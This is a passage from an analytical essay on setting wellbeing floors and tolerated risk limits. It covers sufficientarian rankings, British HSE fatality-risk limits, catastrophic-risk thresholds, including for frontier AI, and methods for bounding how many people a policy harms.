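Raising the money line from $3.00 to $4.20 a day multiplies the headcount by six, because so many people live just above $3.00. The $4.20 line and the two multidimensional measures give similar totals, but they may count different people. One family may have enough money but live in a village without a school, while another has electricity and a latrine but little to spend. If everyone below the World Bank's multidimensional floor is also below $4.20, then 16.1% of Indians are below at least one of the two. If the groups don't overlap, the figure is 31.6%.

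Setting the floor by reported satisfaction would again change who falls below it. Someone who is used to deprivation may answer 6, and a well-paid person whose marriage has just ended may answer 3. A planner who tolerates 5% of people below the floor would find India's situation acceptable at $3.00 a day and unacceptable by the other three measures in the table.

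## How large a chance of falling below the floor is acceptable?

A planner who has chosen a floor still has to set the tolerated risk, α, and specify what that percentage refers to. A 2% limit could apply to each person's chance of falling below the floor, the share of people who fall below it, or the chance that more than a few people do. A policy can meet one of these limits and break another.

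### Several meanings of the same limit

Suppose a planner has set the floor at 4 and is considering three policies for 1,000 people.

- Under X, each person separately has a 1% chance of ending at 2 and otherwise ends at 7.
- Under Y, ten people whom the planner can name in advance end at 2, and the rest end at 7.
- Under Z, there is a 1% chance that everyone ends at 2, and otherwise everyone ends at 7.

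Each of the three policies leaves ten people below the floor on average and has an expected wellbeing of 6.95 per person. The policies differ only in who bears the risk and in whether the bad outcomes happen together.

| Limit | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share of people below the floor: at most 2% | passes | passes | passes |
| Each person's chance of falling below it: at most 2% | passes | fails | passes |
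| Chance that anyone falls below it: at most 5% | fails | fails | passes |
| Chance that more than 20 people fall below it: at most 0.5% | passes | passes | fails |

Y breaks the limit on each person's chance because the ten unlucky people are each certain to end at 2. X breaks the limit on anyone falling below the floor because, with 1,000 separate risks of 1%, somebody almost certainly will. The chance that all 1,000 escape is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Z breaks only the last limit, since there is a 1% chance that everyone falls below the floor. Under X, the chance that more than 20 people fall below it is less than 0.2%.

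The exact form of the risk-constrained rule limits each person's chance of falling below the floor. It stops a planner from putting all the risk on a few people, but it allows Z. A planner who objects to both Y and Z needs two limits, each with its own percentage, and would then have to choose X.

A limit on the chance that anyone falls below the floor is too strict for a large population. If the risks are independent, keeping that chance within 5% means that each person can face a risk of only about 1 in 19,500 in a population of 1,000, and about 1 in 19.5 million in a population of a million. The same limit is reasonable for a crew of six, who could each face a risk of about 1 in 117.

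Whether a policy meets the limit on each person's chance depends on what the planner knows. Suppose the ten people in Y have an undetected allergy to a new medicine. Before anyone is tested, each of the 1,000 people has a 1% chance of being allergic as far as the planner can tell, so Y passes. If a test then identifies the ten, Y fails, even though their allergies haven't changed. The planner could meet the limit by refusing to test, but that would remove the only chance of sparing the ten. To prevent this, the limit could apply to the risks a planner would find with reasonable effort.

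Risks also accumulate across policies. If a government adopts fifty policies like X, and the risks are independent, each person has about a 39% chance of falling below the floor at least once. A limit of 2% per policy can therefore allow a lifetime risk far above 2%.

### Judging prospects or results

The disagreement over Y is partly about when to judge a policy. Judged ex ante, by people's prospects before the outcome is known, X and Z give everyone the same prospect, with an expected wellbeing of 6.95, well above the floor. Under Y, ten people are certain to end at 2. Judged ex post, by what actually happens to people, X and Y look almost the same, because about ten people end at 2 under either.

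The case for judging ex ante is that X treats people more fairly. Everyone has the same chance of a good result, whereas in Y ten people bear a loss so that everyone else gets one. The case for judging ex post is that someone who ends at 2 is no better off for having had a good chance of 7. Expected wellbeing can also conceal serious harm. A person with a 1% chance of ending at 0 and a 99% chance of 7 has an expected wellbeing of 6.93, so a planner who compared only that figure with the floor would overlook the chance of ending at 0.

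*Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism* (Adler, Bossert and colleagues, 2025) extends sufficientarianism to risky policies ex post, by evaluating each possible outcome and weighting it by its probability. It keeps the two-step ranking that gives absolute priority to people below the floor f. The first step now adds up πₛ × (g(wᵢₛ) − g(f)) over all outcomes and over everyone below f in each, where πₛ is the probability of outcome s and wᵢₛ is person i's wellbeing in it. The second step, which only breaks ties, does the same for everyone above f.

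With g(w) = w, the first step gives −20 for all three policies. X and Y leave an average of ten people 2 points short, and Z has a 1% chance of leaving 1,000 people 2 points short. The second step gives 2,970 for each, so the policies rank equally, as they do with any other g.

The ranking treats X, Y and Z as equally good largely because of an axiom that Adler and colleagues call prospect independence of the unconcerned. It requires that the comparison between two policies not depend on people whose prospects are the same under both. Adler and colleagues defend it by arguing that if archaeologists found proof that illness had made Cleopatra's life miserable, this should not change anyone's view of a policy today.

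Adler and colleagues show what this means for shared risks with two people, Ann and Bob, and two equally likely outcomes. In one arrangement, both get 2 in the first outcome and 0 in the second. In the other, Ann gets 2 and Bob gets 0 in one outcome, and the amounts are swapped in the other outcome. Each person has the same prospects in both arrangements, so Adler and colleagues' ranking treats the arrangements as equally good.

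The economist Marc Fleurbaey would prefer Ann and Bob to share a fate, because then neither ends up worse off than the other. His method, as Adler and colleagues describe it, finds the level of wellbeing that would be just as good as each outcome if everyone had it, and then averages those levels. With square roots, the shared fate scores 1 and the separate fates 0.5. The same calculation gives Z a score of 6.95, and X and Y about 6.935. Adler and colleagues object that the method's scores can change even when nobody's prospects do.

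Prioritarians also disagree about whether to judge a policy by people's expected wellbeing or by the wellbeing they end up with. Adding up the square roots of people's expected wellbeing gives 2,636.3 for X and Z and 2,633.4 for Y, so a prioritarian who uses this method objects only to Y. One who takes the square roots of what people actually get, and then averages over outcomes, is indifferent between all three. A planner therefore can't choose the form of the limit just by deciding how much priority the worse off should have.

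### When any chance of falling short comes first

Adler and colleagues' ranking contains no α, so any chance that somebody falls below the floor, however small, takes priority over all gains above it. They consider this distinctive of ex post sufficientarianism, since neither ex ante nor ex post prioritarians treat a very small chance of severe deprivation as a major concern.

The result is hard to accept when the alternative to Z is a policy that puts everyone at exactly 4 for certain. Nobody can fall below the floor under that policy, so the planner must choose it, even though each person's expected wellbeing under Z is 6.95. The planner would have to make the same choice even if the chance of Z's bad outcome were one in a billion.

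Adler and colleagues prove that absolute priority always leads to conflicts of this kind. They use a weak condition: if everyone faces the same risk and everyone has higher expected wellbeing under one policy, that policy is better. The proof works with the numbers from Z:

1. Reduce every result above the floor in Z to 4, so that everyone has a 1% chance of 2 and a 99% chance of 4. Expected wellbeing is now 3.98, so the certain policy is better than this reduced version of Z.
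2. Under absolute priority, results above the floor can't reverse that verdict, so the certain policy is also better than Z itself.
3. But everyone has higher expected wellbeing under Z, so Z is better than the certain policy, which is a contradiction.

A positive α makes the conflict less severe. If each person's chance of falling below the floor can be as high as 2%, the planner can choose Z. If the limit is 0.5%, the planner must again put everyone at 4, even though Z gives everyone higher expected wellbeing. An exception for policies that give everyone the same risk and a better prospect would solve the problem, but few real policies affect everyone alike.

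Absolute priority also conflicts with ordinary expected-utility reasoning, in which a planner scores each outcome by how good it is for society and chooses the policy with the highest expected score. Suppose the outcome is scored 10 if everyone has a wellbeing of 7, 5 if everyone is at 4, and 0 if one person is at 3 and the rest are at 7. A policy with a 99% chance of the best outcome and a 1% chance of the worst has an expected score of 9.9, which is higher than the 5 from a policy that guarantees everyone a 4. With other scores, the chance of the worst outcome might have to be smaller for the planner to choose the risky policy, but some chance would always be small enough. Absolute priority rejects the risky policy however small that chance is.

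Adler and colleagues' own proof doesn't involve risk. With a floor of 4, one person can be at any level from 3 to 4 while everyone else is at 5 or at 6. For each of that person's levels, the outcome must score higher when the others are at 6 than when they are at 5, which leaves a gap between the two scores. The gaps for different levels can't overlap, because any rise in the one person's wellbeing outweighs everyone else's gains. There are more levels between 3 and 4 than there can be separate gaps on a number line, so no set of scores can match this ranking.

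One solution is to ignore wellbeing above the floor. Adler and colleagues call this ex post upper-limit sufficientarianism, and it uses only the first step of their ranking. The planner minimises the expected shortfall, weighted by g, by calculating a single expected value for each policy. But this planner would not object to a policy that lowers everyone's wellbeing from 10 to 4, if 4 is not below the floor. Adler and colleagues also consider maximising the expected number of people who have enough, which has the same fault.

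| Ranking | Counts gains above the floor | Avoids sudden reversals | Uses one expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex post sufficientarianism | yes | no | no |
| Expected number who have enough | no | no | yes |
| Expected weighted shortfall only | no | yes | yes |
| Ex post prioritarianism | yes | yes | yes |

Ex post prioritarianism meets all three conditions but has no floor. A penalty proportional to the shortfall also meets them and keeps the floor. Policy Z has an expected total of 6,950 and an expected shortfall of 20 points, while the certain policy has a total of 4,000 and no shortfall. The planner would therefore choose the certain policy only if the penalty exceeded 147.5 points of wellbeing per point of shortfall.

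### Limiting how bad the worst cases are

A limit on probability, like a headcount, ignores how far people fall. Financial risk managers have a measure that takes this into account, conditional value at risk, which is the average loss in the worst cases. Applied to wellbeing, it leads to a different kind of limit:

- probability limit: Pr(w < f) ≤ α
- worst-case limit: (1/α) × ∫₀^α q(t) dt ≥ c

If all the cases are ranked from worst to best and weighted by probability, q(t) is the wellbeing of the case a share t of the way along. The integral divided by α is the average wellbeing in the worst α of cases, and c is the lowest average the planner will accept.

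The two limits can lead to opposite choices between policies with the same expected wellbeing. In this example, f is 4, c is 3 and α is 2%.

| Policy | Each person's prospects | Expected wellbeing | Chance of falling below 4 | Average in the worst 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 1.5% chance of 0, otherwise 7 | 6.895 | 1.5% | 1.75 |
| K | 3% chance of 3.5, otherwise 7 | 6.895 | 3% | 3.5 |

J passes the probability limit and fails the worst-case limit, while K does the opposite. J averages 1.75 in its worst 2% of cases because three quarters of them are at 0 and the rest are at 7. If wellbeing of 0 is much worse than 3.5, K is surely the better policy, but a planner with only a probability limit would have to reject it.

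Setting c equal to f makes the worst-case limit at least as strict as the probability limit. If more than 2% of cases are below 4, then all of the worst 2% are below 4, and so is their average. A planner who wants to allow mild shortfalls but prevent severe ones therefore needs to set c below f, which means choosing three numbers instead of two.

The worst-case limit also needs better information, because the planner has to measure how much worse 0 is than 3.5 and estimate the size of rare losses, usually from little evidence.

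Averaging the worst cases also leaves open what counts as a case. If a case is one person's possible result, the worst 2% average 4.5 for everyone in X and Z, but 2 for the ten unlucky people in Y. If a case is an outcome for the whole population, the planner looks at mean wellbeing in the worst 2% of outcomes, which is 6.95 in Y, about 6.9 in X and 4.5 in Z. With c at 4, the planner rejects Y on the first reading and nothing on the second. With c at 6, the planner rejects only Z on the second reading.

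### How British regulators chose their limits

Regulators have had to set numerical limits on the chance of one very bad outcome, death. Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains its limits in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992). The limits followed from an inquiry into a new nuclear power station, Sizewell B. After the inquiry, Sir Frank Layfield recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk.

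HSE distinguishes a tolerable risk from an acceptable one. People tolerate a risk if they are willing to live with it to get some benefit and trust that somebody is controlling it properly. They accept a risk if they are prepared to take it more or less as it is. HSE therefore uses two boundaries. Risks above the upper boundary are intolerable, and risks below the second, much lower boundary are broadly acceptable. Operators must make any risk between the two as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

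| Annual risk of death | What it applies to | HSE's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | upper limit for workers | about the most that large groups of workers ordinarily accept |
| 1 in 10,000 | upper limit for the public, from any large industrial plant | at least ten times stricter than for workers |
| 1 in 100,000 | benchmark for the public, from new nuclear stations | proposed at a public inquiry, and broadly achievable and measurable |
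| 1 in 1 million | broadly acceptable risk | too small to change how people behave |

HSE based the limit for workers on the risks of actual jobs. It found that only fishermen and small groups such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers faced a risk above 1 in 1,000. HSE gave much less support for the limit for the public. It thought it clear that the public's risk should be at least ten times lower, but gave no calculation to show why the factor should be ten rather than five or fifty. It noted that 1 in 10,000 happened to match the average annual risk of dying in a traffic accident, and compared 1 in a million with the risk of electrocution at home.

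Such comparisons show what people put up with, which may differ from what they would agree to. A miner may take a dangerous job because there is no other work nearby, and a family living next to a chemical plant is not paid for the danger. HSE recognises that people demand much lower levels of risk when others impose it on them. This supports a stricter limit for the public but not any particular figure.

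HSE also considered limiting the average risk to workers at a plant. Michael Barnes, who led the inquiry into another nuclear station at Hinkley Point, had suggested a limit of 1 in 5,000. HSE rejected the average as a standard of tolerability because it depends on who counts as a worker. A plant could lower its average without making anyone safer by including office staff or others who have no contact with radiation. The same problem affects any α that applies to a share of the population, since adding people who were never at risk reduces the share below the floor.

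These annual risks add up over a lifetime. A worker at the upper limit for forty years has a 3.9% chance of dying from the job. A member of the public who faces a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year for eighty years has a 0.8% chance of dying from it. At 1 in a million a year, the chance is about 1 in 12,500. The public limit also applies to each plant separately, so a person who lives near several could face a higher total risk.

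HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) justifies an upper limit on risk on the moral ground that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. A risk above the limit is therefore unacceptable whatever its benefits. Below the limit, HSE mainly weighs costs against benefits. This approach is close to the risk-constrained rule, except that the operator must keep reducing the risk after meeting the limit.

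At the time, HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million. Suppose 1,000 people living near a plant each face a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000, and a new safety system would reduce it to 1 in 100,000. The system would prevent 0.09 deaths a year on average, worth £90,000 a year. Under ALARP, the operator must install it even if it costs somewhat more than that, because it may refuse only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

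In practice, this weighing of costs and benefits matters more than the upper limits, which HSE says "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, the annual risk of death at work was 1 in 21,438 in construction and 1 in 14,564 in mining and quarrying, including offshore oil and gas, both far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. A limit that no policy comes close to breaking has a shadow price of zero, because tightening it slightly would rule out no policy. HSE also calls its figures guidelines, not rigid benchmarks, so the upper limit is less absolute than the language of unconditional rights suggests.

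### Stricter limits for larger disasters

Limits on each person's risk allow large disasters if they are rare enough, as in Z. HSE therefore has a separate criterion for accidents at a single major industrial site. It proposes that the risk of an accident killing fifty or more people is intolerable if the estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year.

The criterion can be much stricter than the individual limit. If 10,000 people live near a plant and each faces an annual risk of death of 1 in 10,000, one person dies each year on average. If all the deaths occurred in accidents that killed fifty people, such an accident would happen every fifty years on average, 100 times as often as the criterion permits.

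HSE based the figure on Canvey Island, an area of industrial installations on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and once improvements had been made, ministers judged the risk just tolerable. This process was more public than a comparison of accident statistics, but it concerned only one place. HSE warns that the criterion may not be valid for very different disasters, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

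To extend a limit from one size of disaster to another, a planner can use the formula

F(N) ≤ C / Nᵃ

where F(N) is the annual frequency of accidents that kill N people, C is a constant, and a shows how quickly the limit tightens as N grows. If a is 1, the limit allows the same expected number of deaths at every size. Starting from fifty deaths at 1 in 5,000, it allows 1,000 deaths at 1 in 100,000. If a is 2, it allows them at only 1 in 2 million, because the planner treats one large disaster as worse than many small ones with the same number of deaths.

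An a of 1 is easy to justify, since a disaster that kills twenty times as many people should be twenty times rarer. An a above 1 needs another reason, because people who end at 2 in Z are no worse off than people who end at 2 in X, and each victim of a large accident loses as much as someone who dies alone. On Fleurbaey's method, Z is even the best of the three policies. A stricter limit can also increase deaths if it leads a government to spend its safety budget on rare disasters when the money would prevent more deaths on the roads.

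The best reason for going further is that a large disaster can destroy the means of recovery. In X, the 990 people at 7 can help the ten at 2, but if Z turns out badly, nobody can help anyone. This difference should affect the choice only if the wellbeing figures don't already include the help people will get. Otherwise the planner would be counting that help twice.

The argument is strongest for disasters that nobody would survive. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, examined physicists' reassurances about a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States. Some people had feared that the collider might produce a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would set off a reaction consuming the Earth. One team of physicists argued from astronomical evidence that the chance of this was less than 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year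 life.

One team calculated that a ten-year run of the collider had at most a 2 in 100 million chance of destroying the Earth. Kent pointed out that this sounds less reassuring when restated as an expected number of deaths below 120. Another team's most conservative bound, about 1 in 100,000, allows up to 60,000 expected deaths. These are upper bounds, not estimates, and the second team also had theoretical arguments that it thought ruled out the disaster. But Kent shows how badly people can misread a small probability. The first team claimed that its bound made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. That is fifty million ten-year runs, so the bound is consistent with a high probability of destroying the Earth at some point.

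Kent calculated that a risk of global catastrophe must be no higher than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year to be consistent with radiation policy, even if future generations count for nothing. With about six billion people alive, that is an expected six millionths of a death a year. He thought there was a respectable case for a limit many orders of magnitude lower, given the lives of future generations and a reasonable aversion to risk. By contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would have gone ahead with the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of global catastrophe was no more than three in a million.

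It may be impossible to show that an experiment meets a limit of 10⁻¹⁵, because the chance of a mistake in the safety argument could easily be larger. A planner who applied the limit strictly might have to forbid any activity that someone can imagine leading to catastrophe. Kent's more practical recommendation is to agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposes a risky experiment, and to include experts with no stake in the experiment, so that the limit doesn't depend on the figure the physicists involved reach.

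### Where other regulators got their numbers

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviews risk limits in aviation, nuclear power, shipping, spaceflight and the handling of hazardous materials. The review, which was not systematic, found three main ways that regulators set these limits. Most appear to have copied them from another industry or country. Some look at the risks people accept in everyday life or in comparable industries, and a few weigh costs against benefits.

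Many regulators use the same figure for individuals, a 1 in a million chance of death a year, and they may have copied it from one another. If so, their agreement is weak evidence that the figure is right, because it may rest on a few original judgements. The same figure can also serve different purposes. HSE treats 1 in a million as the level below which further precautions are usually unnecessary, while its maximum for the public is a hundred times higher.

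Regulators agree much less about disasters. In a 2020 survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the maximum acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

| Regulator and activity | Unacceptable | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, transport of dangerous substances | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1 million a year |
| Switzerland, fixed installations and tunnels | 1 in 1 billion a year | 1 in 100 billion a year |

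The Swiss limits are 100,000 times stricter at both levels. Part of the difference may come from the activities the limits cover, since a country can't easily stop transporting fuel and chemicals. But it is hard to believe that this explains all of it, or that one country's people care 100,000 times as much about large accidents as the other's.

Some limits differ only because they cover different things. American space regulators used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast during a rocket launch. They replaced these with one limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together. That is 100 in a million, almost the same as the 90 in a million the separate limits added up to. The unit of exposure matters too. American aviation rules limit failures that would prevent a safe landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. For a passenger who flies 100 hours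 a year, that is an annual risk of 1 in 10 million.

Shipping is the main industry in which regulators have tried to derive a limit from costs and benefits. They measured aviation's benefits by company revenue, calculated the ratio of those benefits to deaths, and applied that ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue would miss many benefits of AI, such as fundamental scientific advances. The method also assumes that aviation already strikes the right balance, so regulators who use it rely indirectly on another industry's judgement.

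Koessler and colleagues recommended in 2024 that AI developers use risk limits to help decide which model capabilities should trigger extra safety measures. They advised against treating the limits as a strict rule while estimates of AI risk remain unreliable. This advice is also sensible for other policies with little data. If a planner can't tell a 1% chance from a 5% chance, they can't tell whether a policy meets an α of 2%, and a strict rule rewards whoever produces the lowest estimate.

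A planner can't take an α for a wellbeing floor from any of these figures, because they all concern death, and ending at 3 on a scale of 0 to 10 is usually less bad than dying. But the planner can borrow the reasoning. HSE compares its limits with a background risk of death of about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime, and its public limit of 1 in 10,000 is a hundredth of that. In the UK, about 6% of people reported life satisfaction below 5 in 2023, and a hundredth of that would be an α of 0.06%. A planner could defend a higher figure because low satisfaction is less serious than death and people can recover from it. But the 6% is a doubtful starting point, since many of those people would not be below 5 if governments had done more to help them.

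## Can one floor serve people who differ?

A floor of 4 and a tolerated risk of 2% may not mean the same thing for everyone. People need different amounts of money to live equally well, and two people may give different scores to the same life. Some people have also become so used to hardship that they report being content with it.

### The same income, different lives

Amartya Sen developed his capability approach in the 1980s, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*. The approach treats money as only a means to capabilities such as being well nourished or travelling. Conversion factors are the conditions that determine whether someone can turn resources into capabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* divides them into personal, sociopolitical and environmental conditions. For example, a wheelchair user may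 need more money than a neighbour to get to work, though ramps on buses can reduce the difference. Both need more for heating if the winters are cold.

Suppose that 1,000 adults live alone on £220 a week each, and the floor is an income of £200. A hundred of them have a disability that raises their weekly living costs, by £20 for 50 people, £60 for 30 and £160 for 20. Nobody's income is below the floor, but after paying these extra costs, 30 people have £160 left and 20 have £60. So 50 people, 5% of the population and half of the disabled people, have less than £200 for everything else. If the tolerated risk, α, is 2%, a planner who looks only at incomes would approve a policy that leaves more than twice the permitted share in hardship.

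An income floor can also lead a government to overlook good remedies. If accessible buses and better housing reduced the £160 costs to £20, the 20 people worst affected would have £200 left and reach the floor. Nobody's income would have changed, so the official figures would not improve.

### The same score, different lives

Asking people how satisfied they are avoids the conversion problem, because their answers reflect what they manage to do with their money. But people may use the scale differently. Suppose Ann and Bob have equally good lives and feel the same about them. Ann reserves 10 for perfection and answers 5, while Bob answers 7. With a floor of 6, only Ann counts as badly off.

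Researchers can correct for this by asking both of them to rate the same imaginary people, a method called anchoring vignettes. If Ann consistently rates these people 2 points lower than Bob does, the planner can add 2 to her score for her own life. Cooper and colleagues' survey used five imaginary people in a similar way to give participants a common scale. The correction works only if Ann and Bob picture the same lives and judge themselves as they judge others. If Bob thinks living alone is pleasant and Ann thinks it is sad, they may rate an imaginary person who lives alone differently because their values differ, and the correction would wrongly remove that difference.

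Anchoring vignettes can't correct for adaptation. A woman whose family never let her go to school or work outside the home might sincerely rate her life at 7, using the scale exactly as everyone else does. She is above a floor of 4 if wellbeing means how people feel, but she may be far below any floor worth having if it means what they are able to do. Researchers can't settle which view is right by improving the questionnaire.

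Some contented answers from people in difficult circumstances should still be accepted. A man who loses the use of his legs may be miserable for a year, then find new work and new friends and rate his life at 7. He has built a good life around his condition, whereas the woman may never have had the chance to want anything else. Because their scores look the same, a planner needs other information to tell the cases apart. One option is to count people as below the floor if they report low satisfaction or lack something on a short list of essentials, such as schooling. This would include the woman and still accept the man's own rating, but it would also include some people who went without these things by choice.

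Adaptation also lets a planner meet a satisfaction floor by waiting. If a factory closes, its workers' satisfaction may fall to 3 and climb back to 5 within a few years, even though no jobs have returned. A planner who measures satisfaction only then would conclude that the closure had left nobody below 4.

### What a common floor has to compare

Applying one floor to everybody requires comparing people's levels of wellbeing, whereas adding up wellbeing requires comparing their gains and losses. A planner may be able to make one comparison but not the other.

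Suppose the floor is 4, and a policy raises Ann from 1 to 3 and lowers Bob from 7 to 6. The total rises by 1. If the planner knows only the order of the levels, the squares of these numbers describe the situation just as well. The floor becomes 16, Ann rises from 1 to 9, and Bob drops from 49 to 36. Ann is still below the floor and Bob is still above it, but the total now falls by 5.

Now suppose the planner can compare gains but doesn't know where each person's scale starts. Adding 5 to both of Ann's original scores moves her from 6 to 8. She still gains 2 points, so the policy still raises the total by 1, but she is no longer below the floor.

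| What the planner wants to know | Compare levels between people? | Compare gains and losses between people? |
|---|---|---|
| How many people are below the floor | yes | no |
| Total wellbeing | no | yes |
| Whether anyone loses more than 2 points | no | yes |
| The summed shortfall below the floor | yes | yes |
| How many people would be better off without the policy | no | no |

The risk-constrained rule needs both comparisons, but only a limited comparison of levels. The planner has to find the point on each person's scale where their situation becomes unacceptable, but doesn't have to know whether Ann at 7 is better off than Bob at 6. Counting the people who would be better off without the policy requires no comparison between people, because it compares each person only with themselves.

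### Adjusting the floor to the household, the group or the person

If people need different resources to reach the same wellbeing, a planner can keep one floor for wellbeing and vary the resources. Planners most often do this with a household equivalence scale. In European Union statistics, the first adult counts as 1, each further person aged 14 or over as 0.5 and each younger child as 0.3. A couple with two young children counts as 2.1, so a floor of £200 for a single adult becomes £420 for the family.

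This scale is cheap to administer, since officials need only the number and ages of the people in a home. But its weights are judgements. Another common scale uses the square root of household size, which gives a floor of £400 for a family of four. A family of four with £410 would be above that floor but below the first scale's floor of £420. Neither scale allows for disability, and both assume that members of a household share their money. If one parent keeps most of the £420, the rest of the family may go hungry even though the household is officially at the floor.

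A planner can also set a higher income floor for groups with higher costs, or work out the right income for each person. The table compares ways of helping the 1,000 people with £220 a week.

| Weekly payment | Cost per week | People left with less than £200 after disability costs |
|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | 50 |
| £140 to everyone | £140,000 | 0 |
| £140 to each disabled person | £14,000 | 0 |
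| £40 to each disabled person | £4,000 | 20 |
| Each disabled person's own shortfall | £4,000, plus assessment | 0 |

The payment of £40 equals the disabled group's average shortfall, and it leaves exactly 2% of the population below the floor. A planner with an α of 2% could therefore approve it. But the 20 people still below the floor are a fifth of the disabled group, and each has only £100 left. To give disabled people the same protection as everyone else, the planner would have to apply the 2% limit within each group, so that no more than two of the hundred disabled people could be below the floor. The same objection then applies to smaller groups, such as disabled people in rural areas, about whom there is less data.

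Paying each person's own shortfall gets everyone to the floor for the same £4,000, plus the cost of assessing what each person needs. It is cheaper than paying £140 to every disabled person as long as assessment costs less than £100 per person a week. The heavier burden may fall on the people assessed, who have to show an official how badly they manage and may have to repeat this every year. Some will not apply because of the stigma. If half of the 20 people with the highest costs don't claim, those ten will still have only £60, less than the flat £40 payment would have left them.

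Classifying people by group also stigmatizes them, especially if the planner lowers the group's wellbeing floor instead of raising its income. Suppose no available treatment can bring people with a severe illness above 3. A planner could set their floor at 3 and report that everyone has enough, but this would treat their hardship as acceptable because it is hard to relieve. It is better to keep the floor at 4, record that these people cannot yet reach it, and state how far below it they are. The government will then have a reason to act if a better treatment appears.

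Individual floors also raise the problem of expensive tastes. Dworkin's Louis, who is wretched without claret and plovers' eggs, might need £1,000 a week to be as satisfied as someone else is on £200. The woman whose family kept her at home might need nothing, because she already reports a 7. If the planner tries to bring everyone to the same level of satisfaction, money will go to people with high expectations before it goes to people who have given up hope.

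The planner could refuse to pay for tastes that people chose to develop, but would then have to judge how far people are responsible for their tastes. Louis, for example, may like claret because he grew up with it. A planner who defines the floor by what people are able to do avoids most of this difficulty. Louis can eat an adequate diet on an ordinary income, whereas a person with a £160 disability cost may be unable to. The planner must still decide which abilities to include, but doesn't need to investigate how each person acquired their tastes.

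### People hidden by averages

Under policy B in the original example, mean wellbeing is 7.75 and fifty people are at 3. A planner who sees only the mean can't tell that anyone is below the floor of 4. Averages for separate groups help only if the people in each group are fairly similar.

Finding out how many people a policy harms is harder still. Suppose a trial randomly assigns people to the present benefits system or a new one, and 90% are at or above the floor under each. The planner knows that 10% will be below the floor if the government adopts the new system, which is enough to check whether the system meets a floor requirement. But the trial doesn't show how many people the new system would push below the floor, because nobody can observe the same person under both systems at once. It could be nobody, or it could be 10% of the population if the new system lifted as many others above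 the floor.

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, works out what a planner can still learn. Let p₀ be the share of people at or above the floor under the old system and p₁ the share under the new one. The share that the new system pushes below the floor is then

- at least max(0, p₀ − p₁)
- at most min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

If both shares are 90%, between 0 and 10% of people are worse off. If both are 50%, up to 50% could be. Kallus also gives a case in which each person's two results are independent, like two tosses of a coin. The average effect is zero, but a quarter of people are worse off.

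Information about groups can narrow the range. Suppose the population is half younger and half older people.

| Group | At or above the floor, old system | At or above the floor, new system | Share pushed below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger people | 95% | 85% | 10–15% |
| Older people | 85% | 95% | 0–5% |
| Everyone | 90% | 90% | 5–10% |

At least one person in twenty would fall below the floor because of the new system, even though the overall figures don't change. Kallus proves that these are the tightest limits the data allow. To get an exact figure, the planner would need groups so well defined that the outcome in each group was certain under at least one of the systems.

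The planner could keep younger people on the old system and move older people to the new one, leaving 95% of each group at or above the floor. By Kallus's formula for this kind of policy, between 0% and 5% of people would have done better on the other system. Treating each group according to its average therefore does not guarantee that individuals within it benefit.

The same difficulty arises with measures of the worst-affected people. Kallus (2022), in *Treatment Effect Risk*, points out that a policy can have a positive average effect while harming, say, 10% of the population. Comparing the poorest tenth under one policy with the poorest tenth under another doesn't reveal this, because they may be different people. Kallus analysed a hypothetical change to French job-search counselling and found that it would slightly benefit society as a whole but harm a substantial part of it.

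### What group averages can prove

Often a planner has only the average effect on each group. Lambros and Melo (2025, revised 2026), in *Welfare at Risk*, use such averages to learn about individual losses. The method starts by ranking groups from the worst average change in welfare to the best, and then averaging over the worst-affected share of the population, β. Their central result is that

average change among the worst-affected β of individuals ≤ average change among the worst-affected β when ranked by group

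Suppose welfare falls by 1 point on average in one half of a country and rises by 1 point in the other. The half of the population who lose most, wherever they live, must then have an average change of −1 or lower, because the people in the losing half of the country are a group of that size with an average of −1. The average will be lower than −1 if some people in the losing half of the country fared better than some people in the other half. Kallus had already proved the inequality, as Lambros and Melo acknowledge.

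They then reverse the question, fixing a size of loss and asking how many people it affects. The planner widens the worst-affected share until its average change rises to a chosen threshold, θ. If θ is −0.5 in the example, the losing half averages −1, and adding a sixth of the population from the other half raises the average to −0.5. The share is then two thirds.

Lambros and Melo go too far in interpreting this share as the minimum proportion of people whose change is at or below the threshold. If everyone in the losing half lost exactly 1 point and everyone in the other half gained 1, only half the population lost at least 0.5. Counting two thirds would include a sixth of the population who gained.

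The mistake comes from treating a buffered probability as an ordinary one. *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization* (2021) explains that, for structures that may fail, the buffered probability of failure is the ordinary probability plus the probability of a near miss, with a buffer whose size depends on how severe the failures are. Lambros and Melo's minimum for the buffered share is valid, but it shows only that some two thirds of the population lost an average of at least 0.5 points, not how many people individually lost that much.

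Group averages reveal much less about that headcount. An average loss of 1 point could come from a few people with enormous losses, so the planner needs to know the largest loss anyone could suffer. If the average loss in a group is m, the threshold is a loss of t and nobody can lose more than L, then the share of the group who lose at least t is at least

(m − t) / (L − t)

when m is greater than t. With m at 1, t at 0.5 and L at 5, this is about 11% of the losing half, or 5.6% of the whole population. A planner who allows at most 5% of people to lose that much could reject the policy on this evidence, but one who allows 10% would need to know more.

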